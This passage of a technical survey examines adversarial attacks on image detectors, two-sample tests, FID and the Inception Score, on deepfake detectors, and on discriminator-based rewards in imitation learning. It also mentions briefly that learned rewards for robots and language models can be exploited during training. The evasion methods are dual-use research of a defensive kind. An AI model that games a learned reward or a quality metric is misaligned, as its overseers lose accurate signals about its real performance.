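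Here the attacker's inputs have to both fool the classifier and avoid detection by the test, and these goals can conflict. An attacker who targets only a two-sample test just has to hide a difference between the samples. Good results for these detectors are therefore weaker evidence that a test is robust than surviving the ensemble attack would be.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, argue that MMD measures the wrong kind of difference because it compares average features, while adversarial images also differ in how widely their features spread and how much those features vary when noise is added to the image. They measure the spread with variance discrepancy (VD), the squared difference between the variances of the two sets' kernel features. They measure the response to noise with perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), which adds Gaussian noise to each image several times,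 computes the covariance of the resulting features, and compares these covariances between the sets. USAD combines both statistics and sets its threshold by permutation.

The experiments used batches of CIFAR-10 images perturbed by PGD with a budget of 4/255. In the adaptive attack, the attacker maximises the classifier's loss while minimising the detector's statistic.

| Test | Attack | Power with 10 images | Power with 20 images | Power with 50 images |
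|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | ordinary PGD | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| VD | ordinary PGD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| VD | adaptive | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| PCD | ordinary PGD | 0.49 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| PCD | adaptive | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| USAD | ordinary PGD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| USAD | adaptive | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

VD detected every batch of ten ordinary PGD images but only a fifth of the adaptive batches, so its results on ordinary attacks did not reliably indicate its robustness. USAD, which combines VD and PCD, did much better than either alone. However, an attack on PCD has to average its gradient over many draws of the noise, and using too few would make PCD and USAD look more robust than they are.

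An attacker can also dilute the batch with clean images. When 80% of a batch of 50 images were clean, power against ordinary PGD was 0.78 for VD, 0.35 for USAD and 0.05 for SAMMD, which is no better than chance. So USAD is weaker than VD against dilution, although it resists adaptive attacks better. A power of 0.35 may be enough if the attacker has to send many batches. Over ten independent batches, USAD would raise at least one alarm 99% of the time, but at a 5% false-alarm rate, ten clean batches would also raise one 40% of the time. Zhou and colleagues add that harmless changes in the incoming images can trigger the test too, because it detects any difference in the properties it measures.

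Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, tested monitors for streams of embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent its inputs. An adversary optimised its changes against four simpler statistics: the mean, the covariance, a nearest-neighbour density estimate and kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. The adversary evaded all four, but an MMD test with a suitable Gaussian kernel still detected the change. The best kernel width was close to the spatial scale of the change, with a median ratio of 1.12 over 26 measurements. However, the adversary had not targeted the MMD test. Xu and colleagues' single-test attacks also left several untargeted tests with high power, but those tests lost most of it once the attacker included them in the objective.

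## Experiments: attacks on the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance

The Inception Score and FID both rely on Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. A learned two-sample test trains its kernel or classifier on the kind of data it compares, but these two scores use Inception unchanged on every dataset. An attacker therefore always targets the same network, which was never trained to distinguish real images from generated ones.

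### What the two scores measure

The Inception Score uses the probability p(y|x) that the network gives to each category y for an image x. If p(y) is the average of these probabilities over the whole set, then

IS = exp( E_x[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] ).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln[p(y|x)/p(y)], weighted by p(y|x). Higher scores are better. The score is k if the network gives each image a single category with probability 1 and the images spread evenly over k categories, and it is 1 if every image gets the same probabilities. The formula does not use real images, so the Inception Score is not a dissimilarity.

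FID uses the 2,048 numbers in the network's second-to-last layer as an image's features. It takes their mean μ and covariance Σ over the real images (R) and over the generated ones (G), usually tens of thousands of each:

FID = ‖μ_R − μ_G‖² + Tr( Σ_R + Σ_G − 2(Σ_R Σ_G)^(1/2) ).

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two normal distributions with these means and covariances. For a single feature with standard deviations σ_R and σ_G, it reduces to (μ_R − μ_G)² + (σ_R − σ_G)².

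A discriminator can learn to detect any difference its network can represent. FID compares only the means and covariances of features chosen in advance, so it is zero for any two sets of images that match in those, however different the images look.

### Changing images one at a time

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, attacked both scores with perturbations of single images. To raise FID, they took each real image x and used 100 PGD steps to find the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises

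‖f(x) − f(x + δ)‖,

where f(x) is the list of features. They then computed FID between the original set and the perturbed copy.

When an attack shifts the features much further than they normally vary, it matters much less whether all the images move in the same direction. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel in the mean, but they also widen the spread, which raises the FID. Suppose that a single feature has a standard deviation of 0.2. Raising it by 0.1 in every image gives an FID of 0.01, while raising it in a random half of the images and lowering it in the rest gives only 0.0006. With shifts of 1, the two cases give 1 and 0.67.

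The attack on the Inception Score lowers the network's confidence in the category that the network currently ranks first. As the probabilities for every image become more even across categories, the score approaches 1.

| Images | CIFAR-10: Inception Score | CIFAR-10: FID | ImageNet: Inception Score | ImageNet: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 11.54 | 0 | 250.74 | 0 |
| Perturbed, budget 0.005 | 2.62 | 142 | 3.08 | 3,013 |
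| Perturbed, budget 0.01 | 2.50 | 473 | 2.88 | 7,929 |
| Optimised noise | 94.87 | 9.94 | 136.82 | 1.05 |

A perturbation budget of 0.01 is two and a half brightness steps, and the perturbed photographs look the same as the originals. Yet their Inception Score on ImageNet is only as high as a set with three kinds of picture could get.

If the features respond linearly, FID should quadruple when the budget doubles, because it squares the shift in the features. It rose by a factor of 3.3 on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on ImageNet, which suggests that the response was already levelling off. At equal budgets, FID rose 17 to 21 times as much on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, whereas the root-d rule would predict a factor of 49, since the ImageNet images have seven times as many pixels per edge. This is only a rough check because the two datasets contain different images, but the rule again predicts the correct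 direction and overestimates the rate.

### Noise that scores like photographs

The last row of the table comes from the opposite attack. For each real photograph, Alfarra and colleagues started from random noise and used 100 gradient steps, with no limit on the size of the perturbation, to bring the noise's features close to the photograph's. The results still looked like noise, but their FID to ImageNet was 1.05.

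With the image-by-image approach, FID is at most r² if each noise image lies within a distance r of its photograph in feature space. This holds because FID is the smallest average squared distance that any pairing of the two sets' features could have, given their means and covariances.

The attack on the Inception Score assigned each noise image a random category and optimised the image until the Inception network recognised that category. At CIFAR-10's resolution, the noise scored eight times as high as the real photographs, because it covered all of the network's categories, while CIFAR-10 covers only ten kinds of object.

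These noise images would not survive a retrained discriminator, because even a small network could learn to tell noise from photographs.

### Attacks through the generator's input

A developer who submits a generator rather than a set of images can't change pixels freely, so Alfarra and colleagues also perturbed the input of StyleGAN2, trained on photographs of faces. This generator converts a list of random numbers, z, into an intermediate list, w, before drawing the image. Users often move w towards its average, w̄, by replacing it with αw + (1 − α)w̄. This is called truncation, and lowering α makes the faces cleaner but less varied.

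FID rose from 2.65 without truncation (α = 1) to about 21 at α = 0.7, although the faces had fewer artifacts. Alfarra and colleagues count this as an inconsistency. But the increase is at least partly correct, because truncation reduces the variety of the faces, and FID is lower when a set reproduces the variety of the real images.

They then changed each z to push the features of the resulting image away from those of a real one. FID rose from 2.65 to 31.68 at α = 1 and from 21.33 to 34.10 at α = 0.7. The attacked images at α = 0.7 still looked good but had a slightly worse FID than those at α = 1, which had obvious artifacts. Perturbing w instead, with only 20 steps, raised FID from 2.65 to 6.42 at α = 1. These latent attacks are weaker evidence against FID than the pixel attacks and better evidence that StyleGAN2 itself is fragile, because in some cases the images did get worse and FID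 should have risen.

### Computing FID on a robust network

To repair the score, Alfarra and colleagues replaced Inception with a copy they had adversarially trained on ImageNet, and called the result R-FID. The training perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most κ = 64 or 128, presumably on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. For a 224×224 colour image, even the larger value averages out to a third of a brightness step.

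They repeated the pixel attack on R-FID. The raw numbers are hard to judge because R-FID uses a different network from FID, which changes the scale of the score. StyleGAN2's faces have an FID of 2.65 but an R-FID of 113.8 with κ = 128. It is more useful to compare the attack's R-FID with the R-FID that random noise produces on the same ImageNet photographs, also with κ = 128.

| Attack budget | R-FID after attack | Standard deviation of random noise | R-FID with random noise |
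|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 16.7 |
| 0.02 | 92.1 | 0.2 | 61.3 |
| 0.03 | 264.6 | 0.3 | 128.8 |
| 0.04 | 503.6 | 0.4 | 198.3 |

At a budget of 0.01, R-FID barely rose, whereas ordinary FID had reached 7,929. From 0.02 upwards, the attack raised R-FID more than random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 did. A budget of 0.02 is five brightness steps and hard to see, while the noise is 51 steps and obvious. At the largest budget, 0.08, R-FID reached 960.7. The network gave less protection with κ = 64, where R-FID was 21.0 at a budget of 0.01 and 293.8 at 0.02.

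The Inception Score gained less from the robust network. On CIFAR-10, an attack budget of 0.01 reduced the robust version from 9.94 to 3.91, or 39% of its original value, compared with 22% for the ordinary score. However, the robust version's score for optimised noise was low, at 1.01.

Under the attack on z, R-FID with κ = 128 and no truncation rose 43%, from 113.8 to 162.8, while FID had risen to twelve times its original value. Comparing percentages makes R-FID look more robust than it is, because it starts from a much larger number. In Alfarra and colleagues' samples, though, raising R-FID required far more visible damage to the faces.

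These attacks were adaptive only in that they used the robust network's own gradients. They kept the same objective and search as before, and the study did not include several restarts, a gradient-free search or an attack on the full FID formula. R-FID kept rising as the budget grew, which is a reassuring sign about the gradients. But with no limit on the changes, the attack from random noise lowered R-FID only to 340, which is one of the signs of a failed search that Athalye and colleagues list. That attack may have needed more than 100 steps. The R-FID figures are therefore lower limits on what an attacker could do.

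Alfarra and colleagues also did not compare R-FID with human ratings of different generators. They showed that it rises steadily with noise and blur, which is necessary for a useful quality score but would also be true of many poor ones.

### Resizing and compression

The way images are resized can change FID even without an attack. Inception takes images of 299×299 pixels, so software has to resize images of any other size first. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, compared common image libraries on photographs of faces. Some libraries blur an image in proportion to how much they shrink it, which is correct. Others use a filter of fixed width, which leaves jagged edges and false patterns.

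They resized the same real photographs from 1,024 to 299 pixels per edge with a correct method and with the standard PyTorch one. The FID between the two sets was 4.36, when ideally it would be zero. This mismatch arises in practice when one group shares precomputed features of the real images and another group resizes its generated images with different software. For StyleGAN2, it raised FID from 2.98 to 7.45, an increase larger than most of the differences between the GAN defences that researchers have judged by FID.

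Resizing both the real and the generated images with the same poor method has a smaller effect, but it lowers the score. FID fell from 2.98 to 2.75 for StyleGAN2's faces, and from 65.32 to 57.46 on a set of faces from artworks. Poor resizing removes details that differ between the real and generated images. Parmar and colleagues found that the choice of resizing method could change which of several models, or which stage of one model's training, scored best.

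JPEG compression had a larger effect. Saving real 256×256 photographs at quality 75, the default in one popular library, gave them an FID of about 21 to the uncompressed originals. At the time, a good face generator had an FID of about 3. The root-mean-square change in pixel values from compression was at most about three brightness steps. An attack of similar size raised FID to 7,929 on ImageNet, nearly 400 times the value for compression. The two results come from different photographs, but the gap is so wide that it must come mostly from the direction of the change, as the arithmetic for a single neuron would suggest.

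Compression can also improve FID. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on JPEG photographs of churches. The generator only partly reproduced the compression artifacts, and saving its output at JPEG quality 87 added some of the missing ones. FID fell from 4.00 to 3.48, although compression can only remove information. A developer could do this without gradients or knowledge of the Inception network. Parmar and colleagues recommend storing training images without lossy compression, and they released a standard implementation of FID with correct resizing.

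### Matching categories without changing a pixel

FID uses features from one linear layer before Inception's scores for the ImageNet categories. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, studied how this affects FID on datasets with other subjects. ImageNet has no category for people, so on photographs of faces the network responds to whatever else it recognises. They mapped how much each part of a generated portrait affected FID and found that seat belts, bow ties and academic caps had more effect than faces.

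They then tried to lower FID by choosing which of StyleGAN2's images to keep. In the simplest version, they counted how often Inception ranked each category first for the real images, and selected generated images to match those frequencies. FID fell by about 10% on five datasets.

A second version of the attack gave each of 250,000 generated images a weight and adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimise FID. Sampling 50,000 images with these weights as probabilities reduced FID on faces from 5.30 to 1.78. Across the five datasets, the reductions ranged from 42% to 72%. A developer could present such an improvement as a breakthrough, but the selected images looked no better than the rest, and artifacts were about as common in images with large weights as in those with small weights. The Kernel Inception Distance, an MMD computed on the same features, was just as easy to reduce,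 so the normal approximation in FID does not explain this vulnerability.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call this a form of adversarial attack, though a much weaker one than perturbing images. Every selected image is an unaltered output of the generator, so checking images one at a time could not reveal the attack.

FID can also be misleadingly good without a deliberate attack. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator uses features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. On faces, it reached about the same FID as StyleGAN2, but its faces were more distorted, and people in an earlier study had preferred StyleGAN2's. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues conclude that the pretrained discriminator led the generator to copy ImageNet-like details that improve FID. This matters for many recent GANs, because discriminators built on pretrained networks have become common.

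### Are CLIP and DINOv2 features sturdier?

One response is to compute the Fréchet distance on a different network's features. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tried this after selecting images by weight. The distance fell by 17% to 42% with features from ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, but by only 4% to 11% with features from CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. The Fréchet distance on CLIP features also ranked StyleGAN2 well ahead of Projected FastGAN, in agreement with human judgments.

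But the selection had targeted Inception, so the small effect on CLIP shows that the manipulation did not transfer, much as attacks on one two-sample test left others with high power. It does not show how vulnerable CLIP would be if it were the target.

In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained generators directly to minimize Fréchet distances computed from several networks' features. Earlier attempts had failed because a reliable estimate needs about 50,000 images, far more than fit in one training step. Yang and colleagues kept running averages of the features' statistics over many steps and computed gradients only for the current batch of 1,024 images.

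Their best generators trained on Inception features reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet. ImageNet's real validation photographs score 1.68 against the training photographs, so by this measure the generated images are more realistic than real ones. In a preference study, however, people chose the real photographs more often than images from the strongest generator tested, which had an FID of 0.77.

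Yang and colleagues compare networks by dividing each Fréchet distance by its value for the real validation photographs. A ratio of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training set as real images are. The table gives these ratios for one small generator before and after training on different features. DINOv2 and MAE learned from images without labels, while SigLIP and CLIP learned from images with captions. No generator in the table was trained on CLIP features.

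| Features used as target | Inception | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 1.98 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP | 4.60 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.56 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 |

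Each score improved most when training targeted it, and by much more than the other scores did. When training targeted DINOv2, its ratio fell from 10.13 to 2.11, while CLIP's fell only from 23.30 to 15.83. A good DINOv2 score is therefore weaker evidence of quality for a generator that trained on DINOv2 features. However, none of the newer scores' ratios dropped below 1, whereas Inception's did. Yang and colleagues found that training on the newer features gave objects a better structure than training on Inception, despite a worse FID. The newer features seem to make it harder for a generator to improve its score without improving its images.

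Yang and colleagues propose averaging the ratio over six networks, though they say the average should not replace human evaluation. Averaging makes the score harder to inflate by accident, but the last row shows how a developer could target several networks at once.

### Training on a score until it stops working

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call lowering a Fréchet distance without improving the images "Fréchet hacking". They froze a generator and optimised a single noise pattern to add to all its images, with FID as the only objective. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, even though the pattern was clearly visible. Such an attack would tempt a developer because a lower FID counts as better.

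The problem also appeared in ordinary training on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the ratio for Inception fell by 29.4% while the ratio for CLIP rose by 8.5%, so a developer who tracked only FID would have continued training.

To remedy this, Gao and colleagues make the fixed score partly adversarial again. Alongside the frozen networks, they train another copy of Inception to maximise the Fréchet distance between real and generated images, while the generator minimises it. The extra network could increase the distance just by enlarging its features, since multiplying them by c multiplies the distance by c². To prevent this, they normalise the features so that those of real images always have roughly unit variance in every direction and no correlations. Without this step, training broke down and FID rose to 10.69.

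With the rescaling, a small generator's FID was 0.79, compared with 1.00 when it was trained on frozen networks alone. The average ratio over three networks that took no part in training (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP) fell from 8.45 to 6.03, which is still far from the ratio of 1 for real photographs. Adding the extra network but keeping it frozen made both numbers worse, so the benefit came from retraining it. The method protects a training run, where the generator's developer wants an accurate signal, but it does not stop someone from gaming a published score, which has to stay fixed if results from different groups are to be comparable.

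All these experiments with newer features change a generator's weights, which limits how much any one image can change. They don't show how far a pixel attack with a small budget could move a Fréchet distance on CLIP or DINOv2 features. Standard training doesn't specifically protect these networks against such attacks. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP and DINO networks on images perturbed with a budget of 4/255, and tests them as measures of how similar two images look. The fine-tuning also brought the measures closer to human perception. Such features would be natural candidates for a successor to R-FID, but the paper compares pairs of images, and a score for whole sets would need to be tested separately with attacks on the mean and covariance.

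## Observations of discriminators in use: detectors and learned rewards

Most of the discriminators in the experiments above were built to train a GAN or test a defence. Others are used as detectors or learned rewards. Detectors judge whether an image is real or generated, and people who spread fakes have a motive to mislead them. Learned rewards score a robot or a language model on how closely it behaves like an expert. Training can lead the robot or model to exploit flaws in the reward, because it favours any behaviour that raises the score.

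### One detector under five attacks

In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a detector released by Wang and co-authors. The detector is a ResNet-50 convolutional network trained on 720,000 images, half real and half from a single GAN, and it also recognised images from ten other generators. Carlini and Farid measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that it rates a random generated image as more likely to be generated than a random real one. An AUC of 1 means perfect detection, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 0 means the detector ranks every pair the wrong way round.

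| What the attacker changes | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| Any pixel, by at most one brightness step | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| 40% of the pixels, by at most one brightness step | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| A visible 24×24 patch, the same for every image | 0.97 | 0.085 |
| One setting of the generator, the same for every face | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Any pixel, by at most one step, without access to the detector | 0.96 | 0.22 |

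The AUC stayed above 0.94 under ordinary blurring and JPEG compression because the training images included blurred and compressed ones, but this did not protect against adversarial changes.

The detector was also far more fragile than a classifier. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.02 reduced the share of generated images it caught to 50%, and a length of 0.1 reduced it to 0.1%. Spread over a 224×224 image, a length of 0.02 is about a hundredth of a brightness step per colour value, so saving the image as an ordinary file erases it. The attacks in the table change values by whole steps, so they survive saving. Attacking an ImageNet classifier with the same architecture and image size takes a perturbation over 16 times as long.

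The two networks have the same number of inputs, so the root-d rule can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that generated images differ from real ones only by faint traces, in which case an accurate detector has to be sensitive to small changes. Carlini and Farid suspected that the network may have learned differences in compression history between the real and generated training images, rather than traces of generation, because the average perturbation that fooled it followed the 8×8 grid of JPEG compression. They had not confirmed this.

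Making generated images pass as real took fewer changes than making real images pass as generated. Changing the lowest bit of 1% of the pixels was enough to make half of the generated images pass as real, while making half of the real images pass as generated required changing almost 7%. A second detector, by Frank and co-authors, caught 99% of one GAN's images before a similar attack that changed half of the pixels, and none after it.

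For the last row of the table, Carlini and Farid trained a smaller substitute network, with an AUC of only 0.85, and attacked it instead of the detector itself. Keeping a detector secret is therefore weak protection if an attacker can train a similar one on similar data.

### Sixteen detectors and one set of perturbed images

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built *RAID*, a benchmark of perturbed images that anyone can run through a new detector. It starts from 4,800 real photographs and 19,200 images generated by four text-to-image models, three of them versions of Stable Diffusion. Each generated image has the same file format and compression strength as the matching photograph, which removes the kind of cue that Carlini and Farid suspected. Eddoubi and colleagues then used PGD to perturb all 24,000 images against seven detectors at once, with perturbations limited to 8, 16 and 32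 brightness steps.

Some detectors failed before any attack. The network that Carlini and Farid had attacked scored an AUC of 0.46 on the clean images, slightly worse than guessing. After retraining on images from the same source as the benchmark, it reached 0.99. Eddoubi and colleagues attributed the initial failure to different test images and processing.

Retraining on clean images did not make the detectors robust. An attack with full knowledge of a detector and a budget of 8 steps lowered the AUC of each of the seven to 0.03 or less. Transfer between detectors depended on their architecture. Three of the seven build on CLIP, and at 16 steps a perturbation computed on any one of them lowered the AUC of the other two to 0.20 or less. The same perturbations left the retrained ResNet-50 with an AUC of 0.93 or more. Attacking six detectors together removed most of this protection, and the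 AUC of the seventh, which the attack had not used, fell to between 0.02 and 0.36.

Five recently published detectors had no part in building the benchmark. The table gives their AUC.

| Detector | Clean images | 8 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
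| DDA | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Eddoubi and colleagues made four further detectors by adding a small classifier to existing vision networks. These were more robust, with AUCs falling from 0.82–0.89 to 0.65–0.75 at 16 steps. The vulnerability is general, but its size varies greatly between detectors.

Most of the drop in AUC comes from the direction of the perturbation. When each of the seven original detectors was attacked without being used to craft the attack, AUC fell by 65% to 87% on average, depending on the perturbation budget. Gaussian noise within the same limits reduced it by 10% to 16%.

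Two features of the benchmark make detectors look more vulnerable than they would to a typical evasion. It perturbs real images to look generated as well as the reverse, whereas someone spreading a fake usually controls only the fake. The larger budgets also visibly alter the images. On a similarity index where 1 means identical images, the perturbed versions average 0.85 at 8 steps, 0.63 at 16 and 0.47 at 32, and Eddoubi and colleagues don't call the perturbations imperceptible. The attack using Carlini and Farid's substitute needed only one step, probably because the substitute closely resembled its target in architecture and training data.

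Eddoubi and colleagues also submitted images to two commercial services. Both classified all 50 real photographs as real. Sightengine detected 33 of 50 generated images before the attack and none after, while Hive detected 30 before and 22 after. The perturbations were generated using the seven open detectors, so the attacker needed no access to either service. With 50 images, the drop for Sightengine is clear, but the drop for Hive is only about 1.6 standard errors, treating the two sets as independent. A paired comparison would be more precise, but it can't be made from the published totals.

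Failing the benchmark shows that a detector isn't robust, but passing is weaker evidence of robustness, because the detector may still fail against an attack aimed at it directly.

### What compression and training can do

JPEG compression weakens some of these attacks. Eddoubi and colleagues compressed the perturbed images at quality 75. For the three CLIP-based detectors, this shrank the attack's reduction in AUC from 87–98% to 45–67% at 16 steps, and from 75–94% to 21–49% at 8 steps. Compression helped the four convolutional detectors little. At 16 steps, the attack reduced their AUC by 55–87% without compression and by 56–83% with it. The figures with compression compare compressed attacked images with uncompressed clean ones, so they include any harm from compression itself.

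Social networks recompress most uploads, but this may not protect their detectors from attack. The benchmark's perturbations do not account for compression, and an attacker who expected it could design perturbations that do. Eddoubi and colleagues think these would transfer less well to unknown detectors.

Neither study trained a detector on attacks, so neither measured how much adversarial training would help. Carlini and Farid suggest trying it but expect limited gains, because it only partly protects ordinary classifiers and they consider detection harder. Pydi and Jog's limit on accuracy under attack would also still apply to the detector, regardless of how it was trained.

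Their other suggestion is to add heavy Gaussian noise to each input. By the bound given earlier for noisy inputs, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.1 can change the average output by at most 0.08, whereas a perturbation of that length made the undefended detector fail almost completely. Changing every value by one brightness step could still move the average output by 0.87. Such strong noise might also hide the traces that the detector depends on.

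### Evasion without a small perturbation

A person who wants to get a fake past a detector has no reason to limit themselves to small changes to a single image. Carlini and Farid give the example of a 17-year-old student who invented a candidate for the US Congress, Andrew Walz, and used a portrait generated by StyleGAN2. Twitter verified the candidate's account. The detector they studied rated the portrait 87% likely to be fake, and a perturbed copy 99% likely to be real. But the student didn't need that particular face. If a detector catches 90% of generated portraits and its errors are independent, someone who keeps uploading new ones will need ten attempts on average to get one through.

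Resizing, cropping or recompressing an image often lowers the share of fakes a detector catches by more than ten percentage points, and requires no knowledge of the detector. These changes aren't small perturbations, and neither are the visible patch and the altered generator setting in the first table, though the altered setting produced faces as realistic as before. A Lipschitz limit bounds the effect of a change by its size, so it offers little protection against any of these.

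A forger can tailor an image to evade a fixed detector, but a fact-checker can later recheck that image with a newer detector. Carlini and Farid note that rechecking helps little on social media, where most people see a post within hours.

All these results come from researchers attacking detectors, some of which were in commercial use. They show that evasion is possible and how large its effect is, but they don't measure how often anyone attempts it.

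### Discriminators that flag other attacks

One result seems to contradict the fragility of discriminators. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, Santhanam and Grnarova (2018) trained a classifier and a GAN on the same images, then perturbed test images to fool the classifier. The GAN's discriminator had not been trained on perturbed images, yet it consistently scored them lower than the originals. This held for five kinds of attack on four datasets (handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10). Images from the attacks that did the most damage to the classifier tended to receive the lowest scores.

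The attacks followed the classifier's gradient and did not try to raise the discriminator's score, so the result does not rule out that the discriminator would fail immediately under direct attack. An adaptive attacker would try to fool both networks together, and such attacks evaded one of the sample-set detectors far more often than ordinary attacks did.

In a toy example, Santhanam and Grnarova trained a GAN on a mixture of two normal distributions. Its discriminator also gave high scores to regions that contained no data, which suggests that such an attacker could target those regions.

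The evidence for detection is limited, even against attackers who do not know about the detector. The paper plots scores but reports no detection or false-alarm rates, and some real CIFAR-10 photographs also scored low. The plots include no images with random noise of the same size as the attacks, so the discriminator may have been reacting to noise in general. The simplest threshold the paper proposes is the average score of attacked images, which would miss half of the attacks if their scores were spread evenly around that average.

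The paper also uses the GAN to repair images. Given an attacked image x, it searches for a generator input z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − ln D(G(z)),

which balances closeness to x against the discriminator's score, and passes G(z) to the classifier. Under PGD, accuracy on digits rose from 2% to 81%, compared with 97% on clean images, and on CIFAR-10 from 6% to 53%, compared with 78%. Without the discriminator's term, the CIFAR-10 figure was 47%. Against another iterative attack, repair brought accuracy on digits only from 2% to 15%, and in one case on clothing it lowered accuracy from 50% to 34%. The search takes 5,000 gradient steps, so it may only obfuscate the gradient, like many of the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined.

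### Paying a robot to resemble an expert

In adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator takes the place of a hand-written reward. People first record demonstrations of a task. The discriminator D then learns to tell states s that occur in the demonstrations from states that the learning agent reaches, with the same loss as in the original GAN. The agent receives the reward

R(s) = −ln(1 − D(s))

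and learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. As its behaviour becomes more like the demonstrations, D has to be retrained, and the two continue in alternation.

The reward guides the agent only if D responds to what the agent does. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) found that D often responds to other things instead. Early in training, D can recognize the agent by its clumsy movements. As the agent improves, its movements become less informative, and D relies more on incidental differences, such as the lighting or the positions of other objects. If these differences alone lead D to give a bad attempt a reward of 0.01 and a good one 0.02, the agent has almost nothing to learn from. An image generator can in principle correct any incidental difference because it controls every pixel, but a robot can't control where the objects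 were when it started.

Żołna and colleagues tested this with simulated robot arms, using 64×64-pixel camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block. Adding two irrelevant blocks made the standard method fail, because its discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. Two checks support this explanation. The agent performed considerably better when its episodes started from the same positions as the demonstrations. The discriminator also gave scores near 1 to the demonstrations it had trained on, but below 0.5 to 25 new human demonstrations, as if the agent had produced them.

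This is the saturation problem of overly flexible classifiers. The discriminator correctly classifies the frames as the agent's, so the agent hasn't fooled it, but the basis for that classification is useless as a reward.

### Choosing what the discriminator may use

The usual ways of smoothing a discriminator don't address this failure. Żołna and colleagues found that spectral normalisation improved the standard method slightly, but the method still failed when there were extra blocks. This may be because a discriminator with limited slope can still memorise block positions. Suppose a block covers 8×8 pixels and moving it changes each colour value by 0.5 at both its old and new positions. The Euclidean distance between the two images is then 9.8, so a discriminator with Lipschitz constant 1 can give them scores that differ by as much as 9.8.

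Żołna and colleagues make a similar argument about the variational discriminator bottleneck, which Peng and co-authors proposed in 2018 and which limits how much information about the input the discriminator can use. General regularisation of this kind can reduce overfitting, but it does not distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones. If an irrelevant feature is easier to detect, a tight limit may leave the discriminator with only that feature. Żołna and colleagues report no experiment with the bottleneck.

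Their own method trains the discriminator to ignore irrelevant features. It collects frames from demonstrations and from the agent that differ only in those features, for example the first ten frames of each episode, before the expert or the agent has done anything. Whenever the discriminator separates these frames with an accuracy of at least one half, an extra loss term trains it to do worse on them. The method also ends the agent's episodes soon after they begin to look successful, so that successful frames stay rare in the agent's data and the discriminator continues to associate them with the expert.

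The table gives the approximate best reward, out of a possible 200, in the first 12 hours of training. Both methods use early stopping. Augmentation means random changes to the discriminator's training images, such as cropping, rotation and brightness adjustments.

| Task | Augmentation | Early stopping only | Early stopping and frames to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the block | yes | 165 | 155 |
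| Lift the block | no | 115 | 165 |
| Lift it among two other blocks | yes | 30 | 180 |
| Lift it among two other blocks | no | 5 | 10 |

The frames to ignore were decisive when other blocks were present, but only in combination with augmentation. A designer also has to know of frames in which every difference is irrelevant, which was easy for these tasks but may not be for others.

Later work tries to separate relevant from irrelevant content automatically. *SeMAIL* (2023) learns one model of the task and another of the distractions, and gives the discriminator only the first. In a test with a simulated running cheetah, different videos played behind the expert and the agent. An earlier method that kept the whole image gave its agent almost no positive reward, while the discriminator in *SeMAIL* gave probabilities close to 0.5, which left the agent a usable reward signal.

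*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) instead penalises the discriminator for using features whose link to the label would not hold outside the training set. Its example is a classifier of cows and camels whose output guides a camera operator. If the classifier had learned to recognise cows by the grass around them, the operator could get the output "cow" by filming grass. In this example the policy (the operator) does mislead the discriminator (the classifier), by going somewhere else.

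### Language models trained against a discriminator

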